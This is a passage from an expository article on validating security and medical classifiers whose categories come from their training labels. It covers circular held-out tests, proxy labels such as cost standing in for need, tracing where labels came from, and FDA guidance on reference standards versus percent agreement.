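# Validating classifiers whose categories come from their training: security screening and medical diagnosis

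## How training can define a classifier's categories, and why ordinary testing does not show they are right

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several categories. Airports use classifiers to pick out suspicious bags, border agencies use them to rank cargo and people, and hospitals use them to read scans and warn of infections. Validating a classifier means finding out whether its assignments are right, usually by comparing them with existing answers. In many security and medical systems, however, those answers come from the same process that taught the program its categories, so the comparison cannot reveal a mistake in that process.

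In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 46,642 X-ray scans, largely by packing threat items such as knives into bags themselves. They picked a bag and one or more of 20 kinds of threat item, decided where each item should lie and what should hide it, and sent the bag through an airport scanner. Whether a bag holds a knife depends on what was packed in it, so if a classifier clears a bag with a knife inside, anyone can confirm the error by opening the bag.

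When a border system scores a traveller as "high risk", it means that the traveller's score was above a threshold. If officers search the traveller and find nothing, the score may still have been reasonable, since most risks never materialise, and further inspection of the traveller will not settle whether it was. According to Fortune (2024), US immigration authorities rank people with pending cases by a "Hurricane Score" of 1 to 5, for the risk that they will fail to check in with officers. A person is a "4" only because the system produced that score, although someone can record whether the person later misses a check-in, unless the person is in detention and has none to miss.

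These cases differ in whether the target condition (the state of the world the classifier is meant to detect) is present or absent independently of the system.

### Labels, scores and the usual measures

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and put cases that score above a cut-off in the flagged category. The formula for the score has many adjustable values, and training determines these values. Developers collect cases that each have a label, the category recorded for that case. The label source is the people, records, instruments or other programs that produced the labels, together with the rule they followed. Training then adjusts the values to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels.

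Miao, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SIXray*, state this aim as a formula for a set of 1,059,231 X-ray images from subway stations. They minimise the expected value of |y* − f(x; θ)|², where x is an image, y* its label, θ the adjustable values and f(x; θ) the program's output. They call y* the "ground truth", the usual name in machine learning for labels treated as correct. In their data, y* records what human security inspectors reported for the bag, and the formula has no term for what the bag actually contained.

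A program can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers keep some cases back for testing. Miao and colleagues kept back 20%. A held-out test uses these cases, whose labels were made in the same way as the training labels. The invented figures below show how testers usually express the result. They describe 10,000 bags, of which 100 hold a prohibited item, close to the share of under 1% in the subway images.

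| | Item present | Item absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 |

Sensitivity is the share of bags with an item that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bags without an item that it clears, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged bags that hold an item, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the item is. Only 949 of Velayudhan and colleagues' scans show a bag without a threat, and on a similar mix the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 99.9%.

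All of this arithmetic takes the column headings for granted. Someone has to know which bags belong under "item present".

### Four routes by which training fixes a category

Often nobody does know, and the training process supplies the answer. It can do so by four routes, which many systems combine.

The most familiar way to define the categories is to copy expert judgement. For the subway images, inspectors decided which scans showed a gun or a knife. *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (2021) describes a stricter procedure, in which professional inspectors at an international airport marked each prohibited item and a second inspector checked every mark and looked for omissions. The second check catches slips, but it is less likely to catch an item that an X-ray image hides from any trained inspector, because both inspectors work from the same image. Medicine uses the same method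 whenever radiologists sort images into healthy and not healthy. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how such labels come about, describes a project in which neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and developers then treated the painted images as the true values.

When no expert has judged the cases, developers may train a classifier to predict a recorded substitute for what they want to know. For example, a hospital that wants to find patients with high "healthcare need" has no record of need, but it has billing records, so a developer may train the model to predict cost of care. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about such choices. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, cheap, portable and predictable, and they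 sometimes replaced a candidate that proved hard to predict. A model may therefore score well on tests partly because its developers chose an easy target.

US Customs and Border Protection wanted to know how well its cargo system identified containers that might carry terrorist weapons, although no inspection had ever found one. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit for Congress, describes how a consulting firm defined "proxy positives", which were shipments with signs of materials or behaviour that the firm believed resembled those of a terrorist threat. Nobody could check the resemblance. The cargo system used weighted rules rather than a trained model, but a model trained on past seizures would likewise use those seizures as a substitute for terrorist shipments. Seizure records also exist only for shipments that somebody chose to inspect. *Target Recoverability under Selective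 Labels* (2026) examines the same difficulty for heart patients.

A category can also come from setting a cut-off on a score. The cargo system adds up the weights of the rules that a shipment triggers and divides the totals into low, medium and high risk. In intensive care, the SOFA score grades the failure of six organ systems. For the liver, a blood bilirubin level of up to 1.2 mg/dl counts as 0 points, a level above that and up to 1.9 as 1 point, and so on up to 4 points. Two patients at 1.2 and 1.3 mg/dl therefore get different scores, although their bilirubin levels differ very little. Under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, a patient without earlier organ trouble has sepsis if the total SOFA score reaches 2 points and doctors suspect or have confirmed an infection.

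Finally, an algorithm may find the groups itself, without labels. Clustering groups cases that are close together by some measure of distance, and anomaly detection flags cases far from the rest. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) mentions a "Passport Anomaly Model" among the systems that the US Department of Homeland Security has declared. In a standard anomaly detector, "anomalous" means unlike the training records, which may be true of both a forged passport and a genuine one from a country that issues few. Medical researchers use clustering to divide patients with the same diagnosis into subgroups by their laboratory values, and the number of subgroups depends partly on the algorithm and its settings.

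### Why a held-out test is circular

If the inspectors who labelled the 10,000 bags noticed only 80 of the 100 prohibited items, the 20 bags containing the others would be labelled "absent". If the same inspectors had also labelled the training images and missed the same kinds of item, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to miss them too. A classifier that reproduced the inspectors' judgements perfectly would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity on the held-out test, even though it missed 20 of the 100 prohibited items, because the test compares its output only with the inspectors' labels.

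Let D = 1 if the item is present, L = 1 if the label says so, and C = 1 if the classifier flags the bag. The tester wants to know P(C = 1 | D = 1), the probability of a flag given an item, but the held-out test estimates P(C = 1 | L = 1). If C always matches L, the probability the tester wants equals P(L = 1 | D = 1), which is the inspectors' sensitivity. Adding held-out cases will not reveal this value, because the data do not record D. The test can even penalise an improvement on the inspectors' labels, since it would count 10 false alarms against a classifier that found 10 of the 20 overlooked items.

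Textbook accounts of testing are consistent with this. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault diagnosis in bearings, states the standard view that performance on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of a model's true risk, roughly its expected error on new cases. This holds as long as "error" means disagreement with the label.

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) give the clearest medical example in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*. They trained a neural network to predict the liver SOFA score from 43 measurements, including bilirubin, using records of 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim. It reached 97% accuracy on the test data. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what a program would get by answering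 0 every time. The network had learned the bilirubin thresholds that define the score and almost nothing else about the liver.

Their result for sepsis is arguably more troubling. A simple statistical model that used only the field "suspected infection" accounted for 98% of the variation in the sepsis labels. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had an organ failure score below 2, so nearly every patient with a suspected infection counted as septic. The data marked an infection as suspected by the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture, so a model given this field could score very well by detecting that a doctor had already acted. This set-up is common. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, point to a review in which 21 of 22 studies of sepsis prediction took their labels from a consensus rule, and argue that the datasets behind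 them also contained the measurements on which the rule depends.

Hagmann and colleagues object to using the same measurement both as an input and to define the label. They do not object to diagnosing by a consensus definition. Removing the measurement from the inputs ends the double use, but the broader circularity remains because the label still comes from the rule and the test still measures agreement with it.

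The usual precautions also fail to show that the categories are right. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) describes a design that kept the held-out cases out of every step of model fitting. The paper still treats its result as internal and recommends confirming it on data from a new hospital, a later period or a newly recruited group of patients. Such data would show whether the classifier works beyond the original setting. But if the new hospital diagnoses by the same rule, its labels share a source with the training labels and contain any flaw in that rule. Detecting such a flaw requires an independent check, meaning evidence about a case that neither the label source nor the classifier produced. The strongest form is a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the target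 condition is present.

Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, tried to measure the gap directly, using subject labels on scientific records. Models trained on a database's working labels scored up to about 0.64 against further working labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Against 1,000 records that Vasquez had reviewed by hand, the score was about 0.37. The size of the drop deserves little weight, because the scoring rules also changed between the tests and only one person reviewed the labels. Vasquez also reports a score of about 0.95 for models trained and tested on the curated subject headings of a medical literature database, and treats this as a reliable estimate of capability. But those training and test labels also share a source, so the score shows close agreement with careful indexers and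 is only as trustworthy as their labels.

In a conference talk, Busse-Grawitz (2019) argued that security researchers need a dataset that represents the truth to judge a model, but must already know a good deal about the truth to tell whether the dataset represents it. A team that turned to machine learning because it lacked that knowledge cannot get it from testing the model.

A held-out test can still show that the classifier has learned a stable pattern, not just memorised its training cases, and that the pattern carries over to new cases of a similar kind with labels of a similar kind. It also allows a fair comparison between two classifiers meant to reproduce the same labels. A poor result is informative too, because a program that cannot reproduce the inspectors' judgement cannot replace them. Where the labels record the target condition itself, as with the packed suitcases, a held-out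 test does measure detection, but only of items hidden the way the researchers hid them.

### Constructed categories and arbitrary ones

Högberg and colleagues, writing for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that no test is free of human choices. Every ground truth results from decisions about what to observe, with which instruments, under which categories and in whose judgement, and they argue that other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They apply this to direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd votes and synthetic data. One of their examples is a standard dataset of mushrooms, whose makers put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class and did not preserve which ones these were. Another is a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of ground. Its developers then merged the types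 into 5, and a new classifier reached 92%. Whether the 5 types are more correct depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart, not on the higher accuracy. They conclude that reliability is always "situated", meaning that it holds for a particular context, and that developers should document their choices and test models against more than one ground truth.

The paper answers four opposing views. The first is that the datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, and the paper replies that different steps would have led to different data. The second treats the expert as an oracle or a neutral sensor. The paper's reply, which is its best supported, cites the finding that medical experts disagree with each other and, on a second reading, with themselves. The third is that more or richer data will solve the problem. The paper replies that performance may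 improve while the dependence on choices remains. The example of the bags supports this reply, since a million more labels from the same inspectors would repeat the same omissions. The fourth is that documenting all this takes too much work. The paper concedes that it takes work and calls that work necessary, but does not estimate how much is needed.

The reply to the first view shows only that labels depend on choices. A critic can accept all of those choices and still maintain that opening a suitcase is a better way to learn its contents than looking at an X-ray image. The authors presumably agree, since they speak of better ground truths themselves. Even when the contents of a suitcase are known, someone has to choose the categories. Velayudhan and colleagues decided to count nail cutters and power banks as threats, though whether a given bag contains a nail cutter is a matter of fact.

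A constructed category is arbitrary only if its boundary corresponds to nothing outside the process that drew it. The sepsis threshold could have been 3 points instead of 2, but if patients who meet it die more often than patients who don't, the category predicts an outcome that is not part of its definition.

The cargo scores show how modest such a link can be. GAO reports that, over one year, the system had rated 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat as high risk, compared with 3.6% of the examined shipments in which they found none. A shipment with a potential threat was therefore about 1.75 times as likely to carry the rating, so "high risk" was probably not arbitrary. The comparison is rough because the score itself influenced which shipments officers examined, and because a "potential threat" was still a stand-in for an actual one. The system had rated the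 other 93.7% of shipments with a potential threat as medium or low risk.

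## Stating what the category should detect and tracing where its labels came from

Validating a classifier starts with writing down what its category should detect and then finding out what its labels record. The validator needs to know in which cases the two differ, and how often. Most of this work comes before testing and requires documents, conversations with the people who made the labels, and a sample of cases to review.

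### From a category name to a target condition

A name like "abnormal" or "high risk" is too vague to test. The validator should replace it with a target condition that is true or false of a case regardless of what the classifier outputs, and say when the condition must hold. For a scan, "abnormal" might become "the patient has a collapsed lung at the time of the X-ray". For a container, "high risk" might become "the container holds an undeclared firearm". A prediction about a person needs a time limit, such as "misses a check-in within 90 days". If nobody responsible for the system can state such a condition, the category doesn't have one yet.

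The statement should also name the action that follows a flag, because the same finding can belong in a category for one purpose and not for another. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a field study of a US hospital, describes managers trying out a tool that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" and moves the abnormal ones up the radiologists' queue. The managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many X-rays would move up. An enlarged heart is still a medical abnormality, but the hospital wanted the label to show which X-rays to read first.

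### Tracing a label to the event that produced it

The validator should record who or what assigned each label, or each batch of labels made in the same way, along with when they did so, what information they had and what rule they followed. Developers often know that these details matter. Högberg (2025), in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students working on medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, and found that they ranked their sources. One trusted pathologists' judgement over radiologists' readings of images from the same case. Another, who works on breast cancer, preferred data from university hospitals and cited studies in which, at the extreme, one hospital was four times as accurate as another. A pooled dataset should therefore record which hospital each label came from. However, a dataset limited to the best hospitals may not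 represent patients elsewhere.

The labeller and the classifier may have had different information. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier that looks for a common flaw in source code, where data can overflow the memory set aside for it. Its developers cut each piece of code to 50 symbols and replaced the numbers with placeholders. This could remove the size of the memory or of the data, making it impossible to tell from the remaining text whether the flaw was there. The label might still be right about the original code, but the classifier had no proper basis for reproducing it. Arp and colleagues found signs that it relied on incidental symbols instead.

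A label can depend on when it is assigned. The breast cancer researcher gave more weight to whether a woman had cancer five years after screening than to what the radiologist wrote at the time, because the tool should find early signs that radiologists overlook. But a cancer diagnosed in the fifth year may not have existed in the first. Verdicts on suspected malware can also change, so Arp and colleagues advise waiting until they settle before using them as labels.

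The labelling rule includes how the developers treated unlabelled cases. One of Högberg's interviewees, who trains programs to find anomalies in ultrasound images, pointed out that someone may have seen an anomaly even when the record doesn't mention one. Another interviewee thought that a heart attack would rarely go unrecorded, but that type 2 diabetes without medication easily could. The validator should check whether blanks in the dataset were all changed to "absent" and, if so, restore them as a separate value where possible.

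The validator can then list how a case with the target condition could come to be labelled "absent", and how a case without it could come to be labelled "present", and examine cases to see which of these errors occur. Arp and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of labels or investigating false positives, meaning cases that the classifier flagged although the label says "absent". Checking only false positives can make a classifier look better than it is, because every label that changes turns an apparent error into a success, while the errors that the classifier shares with its labels stay hidden. A random sample avoids this bias, but if 1% of the cases are positive, a sample of 200 will contain only about two of them. Drawing separate samples from the cases labelled "present" and "absent" is better.

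### Five radiology tools and the labels behind them

In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, managers asked early on who had labelled the cases, but they asked how the labelling was done only after they were disappointed with the tools. The researchers observed the radiology department from January to November 2019, while it evaluated five tools, all of which came with impressive results. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews.

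Most of these results were AUC values. The AUC runs from 0 to 1 and gives the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The labels determine which cases count as positive or negative. For the brain tumour tool, the developers used a similar measure of how well two outlines match.

| Tool | Reported result | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Outcome |
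|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 for agreement within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Went forward |
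| Mammogram reading | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement, some pathology and three-month follow-up | Unclear |

None of the five tools met expectations in the hospital's own pilots. When the managers projected one of the brain tumour outlines on a screen, it included half the scalp, and one manager called it "atrocious". The bone age tool's estimates often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists. The article gives no accuracy figures for the pilots, so a reader cannot tell how far each tool fell short.

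The managers looked for an explanation in their own labels. They put their senior specialist's tumour outline on the screen, found fault with that too, and disagreed about how they would have drawn it. Several standards for outlining tumours exist, and they give different results. For bone age, hospitals use different reference atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same hand differently on another day. One manager admitted to having no idea how good the experts were, and so no idea whether their opinions were fit to train or test a machine.

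Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing "know-what", the verdict an expert records, from "know-how", the practice of reaching a verdict good enough to act on. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier ones, considers the patient's history, and may order an ultrasound or a biopsy or call a colleague, but the label records only the final verdict. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the clinical details that the hospital's radiologists thought important.

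In the study behind the mammogram tool, human readers judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, to put them on equal terms with the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues note that reading this way in a clinic would count as malpractice. They treat these readers as the source of the tool's labels, but in their own summary they give biopsies as the source. The readers may instead have supplied the human score that the tool beat. If so, the labels were fairly sound but the comparison was flawed, because the tool's lead of 0.11 was over radiologists who lacked information they normally use.

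The table also suggests that the two breast pilots tested the tools against weaker labels than the developers had used. If a tool trained on biopsy results found a cancer that the hospital's radiologist had overlooked, the pilot would have counted it as an error. One manager said of the mammogram tool that there were many situations in which the model was wrong and many in which the radiologist was. The managers knew that pathology or long-term follow-up would have been better, but these are expensive and often out of reach. (A panel of experts is a common compromise, which the next section takes up.)

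The managers went ahead with three tools despite the poor pilot results because they also considered what each would be used for. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. They could tolerate false alarms from the chest tool, which only reordered a queue, as long as it did not miss urgent cases.

A qualitative study of one department can document how people came to doubt a set of labels, but it cannot estimate how often reported accuracy fails to carry over to a new hospital, because the managers picked these five tools for their reputations. It also cannot separate the effect of poor labels from that of different scanners, patients or local conventions, any of which could have caused the same disappointment.

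### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

The radiologists doubted whether their labels were correct, but even a correct label can record something other than the target condition. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

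The program predicted that label well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a given score meant roughly the same cost for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes and hypertension among Black patients at the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care. A program that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated their needs, even though its inputs excluded race.

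Obermeyer and colleagues next trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on conditions, so a test against cost records would have favoured the cost model.

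The more widely quoted figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This measures the gap at the cut-off, which the relabelled model did not close. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions.

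The new label, the number of chronic conditions, is also a substitute, though it is closer to the target condition than the old one. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. A condition also enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are.

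Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that even a label of the right kind can miss the target. In Tal's main example, from 1995, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues were training programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors suggested that this was probably because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The records of deaths were correct, and the rule accurately described past patients, but a hospital that followed it would have given asthmatics a lower priority for admission.

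The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, which no hospital records. Tal uses "target specification bias" to mean the gap between that risk and an accurately recorded outcome. It differs from substituting cost for need, where the label and the target are different kinds of thing and a better label may help. Better death records would not have fixed the rule about asthma. Tal suggests asking what the labels reflect, what their makers intended them to reflect, and how that intention differs from what decision makers want to predict, though developers ask this last question least often.

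Tal argues that calling a model accurate because it predicts what actually happens confuses the label with the target, and draws a comparison with atomic clocks. The definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore don't treat any clock as perfectly accurate. They estimate how far each one departs from the definition, and include that error when they calibrate another clock against it.

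The comparison also raises a difficulty for Tal. Physicists have a good theory of how heat or a magnetic field shifts a clock, but hospitals know much less about how treatment changes each patient's chances. "The same care" could also mean treatment at home, on a ward or in intensive care, and the patients at greatest risk may differ between the three. A validator can at least require the hospital to specify which it means. The argument applies most strongly where somebody acts on a case before the outcome appears, and only weakly to the contents of a suitcase, which are the same whether or not an officer looks inside.

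### Labels for "threat"

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of their study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) report how often ten common faults occur in published security research. Two reviewers read each of 30 papers from leading conferences. They judged inaccurate labels to be fully present in 10% of the papers, compared with 60% for unrepresentative data. The 10% is probably too low, because the reviewers counted a fault only if it was clear from the paper or its data and code, so they would have missed wrong labels that nobody had noticed. The papers deal with malware, network attacks and similar problems, so the figure does not apply to baggage or border screening.

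Malware researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs that do not always agree. In one experiment, Arp and colleagues used malicious apps that at least ten scanners had detected, so the label was itself a cut-off applied to the outputs of other classifiers. The experiment also showed why a label record should include where the cases came from. A well-known detector had a sensitivity of 96.4% when the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones from Google Play, but 84.6% when both came from Google Play. With the mixed sources, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

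To measure the effect of wrong labels, Arp and colleagues flipped 9.7% of a malware detector's training labels at random. Sensitivity barely changed, but positive predictive value fell from 90% to 34%. A standard program for finding suspect labels then caught 84% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the rest. Training on the cleaned data brought positive predictive value back to 89%, with a sensitivity of about 86%. They conclude that such methods can be good enough in practice, which is reasonable for random mistakes, because similar cases carry the opposite label. But if every inspector overlooks the same kind of concealed item, similar cases all carry the same wrong label, and a program that looks for inconsistent labels will not detect the error.

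Customs data tend to contain this more stubborn kind of error. An officer who finds contraband in a container records a seizure. A developer later labels the seizures "threat" and everything else "no threat". This may put counterfeit shoes and explosives under one label, and it mixes containers that officers searched and found clean with containers that nobody opened. The validator should ask for at least three values (contraband found, searched but nothing found, and not searched), along with what the officers found and how thoroughly they looked.

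A watchlist entry is even further from the target condition. It records that an official, using the information available that day, judged someone suspicious enough to list. A computer must then match the entry to a traveller, perhaps on little more than a name and a date of birth, before it can label that traveller. A classifier trained on such labels learns to pick out people who resemble those already listed, whether or not anyone listed was dangerous. The record should give the reason and date of each listing, and any later removal, conviction or closed investigation.

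### Labels written by language models

Hospitals hold large numbers of scans that come with a radiologist's written report but no label. A developer can have a language model read each report and record, for example, "collapsed lung: present". This is far cheaper than paying radiologists to reread the scans, but the label then depends on the model's reading of the report as well as the radiologist's reading of the scan.

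The model can mislabel an X-ray when the report denies a finding, hedges about it, or mentions one that has since healed. Labels can also be wrong because the report omits a condition, either because the radiologist overlooked it or because the treating doctors already knew about it. Suppose that reports mention 80% of the collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays, and that the model detects 95% of those mentions. If it never records a collapse that the report omits, the labels capture 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of the collapsed lungs. A developer can measure the 95% by checking the labels against the reports, but measuring the 76% requires another source of information about the patients.

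The model's instructions and version are both part of the labelling rule, since a new version may treat "cannot exclude" differently. The validator should keep a record of both, along with the model's raw answers. The validator should also ask whether radiologists wrote the reports with the help of an image-reading program, because some of the labels may then repeat that program's mistakes.

### A completed label record

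The record below is for an imagined tool that flags chest X-rays. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Target condition | A collapsed lung that needs treatment the same day, present at the time of the X-ray |
| Action after a flag | The X-ray moves to the front of the queue; a radiologist still reads every X-ray |
| Cases | 40,000 X-rays from two hospitals, 2021 to 2024, with the hospital noted for each |
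| Label source | A language model that read the radiologists' reports; version and instructions on file |
| Information | The radiologist had the X-ray, earlier images and the referral note; the language model had the report; the classifier has one X-ray |
| Time | Radiologists reported within a day; the model labelled all reports in March 2025 |
| Rule | "Present" if the report states or suspects a collapsed lung, otherwise "absent" |
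| Blanks | 6,000 reports do not mention the lungs' expansion; all of them count as "absent" |
| Result | 800 "present", 39,200 "absent" |
| Check of labels against reports | Two radiologists reread 200 reports from each group; 14 "present" labels and 1 "absent" label were wrong |
| "Present" without the target condition | Small collapses that need no treatment; suspicions that a later scan ruled out; patients already treated, whose X-rays show a chest drain |
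| "Absent" with the target condition | Collapses that the radiologist overlooked, or left out because the ward already knew |
| Independent evidence | CT scans within 24 hours for 1,900 patients, most of them seriously ill |

The entry on chest drains should worry the validator, because a classifier could score well by recognising the drain, and patients who already have one no longer need priority. In the check against reports, 14 errors in 200 "present" labels suggest that about 56 of the 800 are wrong. One error in 200 "absent" labels would mean that the language model failed to record about 196 reported collapses across all 39,200. Because that estimate rests on a single error, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to more than 1,000, so the team should reread many more of the "absent" reports before relying on these labels.

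## Choosing what to compare the classifier with

Once the label record is complete, the validator has to choose a benchmark, the set of answers to check the classifier's answers against when counting its errors. In the invented record for the chest X-ray tool, the radiologists' reports cover all 40,000 X-rays but miss some collapsed lungs. CT scans are more reliable, but only 1,900 patients had one.

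*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives a non-binding rule for choosing what to compare a test with. It was published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical tests before they go on sale, and it covers tests whose final result is positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to a classifier with a cut-off, because it also gives one of two results.

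### Four options and the claims they allow

The guidance offers four options, depending on whether a reference standard exists and how practical it is to use.

| Situation | Comparison | What the developer may report |
|---|---|---|
| A reference standard exists | Apply it to everyone in the study | Sensitivity and specificity |
| It exists but is impractical for everyone | Apply a cheaper method to everyone and the reference standard to some | Sensitivity and specificity, corrected for the partial checking |
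| None exists, but experts can construct one | Apply the constructed standard | Sensitivity and specificity under that standard |
| None exists and nobody can construct one | Compare with another method | Percent agreement only |

The FDA considers a full comparison with a reference standard to be statistically the best approach. The calculation is simple and the results mean what readers expect. But the cost can be high, and if the reference standard is a CT scan, giving one to every patient would expose thousands of healthy people to radiation.

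Applying the standard to some of the patients avoids most of that cost. The FDA suggests choosing them at random, or checking every case where the classifier and the cheaper method disagree plus a random sample of those where they agree. The 1,900 CT patients are not such a sample, because doctors chose them for being seriously ill. (A later section explains how to correct for partial checking.)

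Without a reference standard, the developer calculates percent agreement with another method, using the same arithmetic as for sensitivity and specificity. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positives that the classifier also flags, and negative percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's negatives that the classifier also clears. The developer cannot report a positive predictive value because nobody has established which people have the condition.

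The wording matters because a hospital that reads "91% sensitivity" will expect the classifier to miss 9% of patients with the disease, whereas "91% agreement with radiologists" should lead it to ask how many patients the radiologists miss. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, applies the same rule to AI. It accepts either a widely agreed standard or a substitute that correlates closely with the clinical outcome, and says that developers with neither should drop claims of accuracy.

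One weakness of the rule is that the FDA lets "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the best available, and therefore as the reference standard. A profession can adopt a method that is often wrong, and developers may then report sensitivity against it. The FDA acknowledges that some accepted standards make more than a negligible number of errors, and advises developers who use one to consult the agency before starting a study. A validator who sees a reported sensitivity should still ask how often the reference standard is wrong.

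### When two methods agree and are both wrong

The guidance illustrates the problem with an invented study of 220 people, 51 of whom have the target condition. A new test flags 44 of the 51 and one of the 169 others, so its sensitivity is 86.3% and its specificity is 99.4%. But the developer can compare the test only with an older method.

| New test | Older method | People | With the condition | Without it |
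|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The developer sees only the first three columns, and calculates from them a positive percent agreement of 40 out of 44 (90.9%) and a negative percent agreement of 171 out of 176 (97.2%). The two methods agree on 211 people, but both are wrong about seven of them.

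Six of those seven have the condition, and both methods missed them. Positive agreement is calculated from 44 people who don't include these six, which is the main reason 90.9% is higher than the true sensitivity. Negative agreement is too low because it counts against the new test five people who have the condition and were found only by that test.

The classifier and the comparison method are likely to share more errors when the comparison method also supplied the classifier's training labels, as the baggage inspectors did in the first section's example.

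Poor agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the classifier could be bad or it could be better than the method it is compared with. The FDA states that statistics cannot show which is true. A developer who believes that a classifier outperforms radiologists therefore needs evidence other than radiologists' opinions. This is the strongest practical argument for constructing a standard even when it is expensive.

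### What agreement is a percentage of

The percentage of agreement between two methods depends on which method's positives go in the denominator. In a second invented example from the guidance, the older method flags 59 of 572 people, a new test flags 41, and 40 people are in both groups. Positive percent agreement divides by the older method's positives, which gives 40 out of 59, or 67.8%. A developer who divided by the new test's positives would get 40 out of 41, or 97.6%, and could also call that "agreement". The FDA therefore asks developers to state which calculation they did.

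Overall agreement hides this difference. The two methods give the same result for 552 of the 572 people, or 96.5%, mostly because 512 people are negative on both. The FDA discourages developers from reporting overall agreement alone. In airport screening, where prohibited items are rare, a program that never flagged anything would agree with the inspectors about nearly every bag.

Agreement also changes with how common the condition is, even if neither method changes. In the FDA's example of 220 people, multiplying the number without the condition by four lowers positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%. If only 1% of people had the condition, the same error rates would give about 43%. Most of the older method's positives would then be false alarms, and each correct negative result from the new test on those people would lower the agreement. The new test's sensitivity would still be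 86.3%. A percent agreement from a specialist clinic, or from a test set full of packed knives, is therefore a poor predictor of agreement elsewhere.

### Retesting only the disagreements

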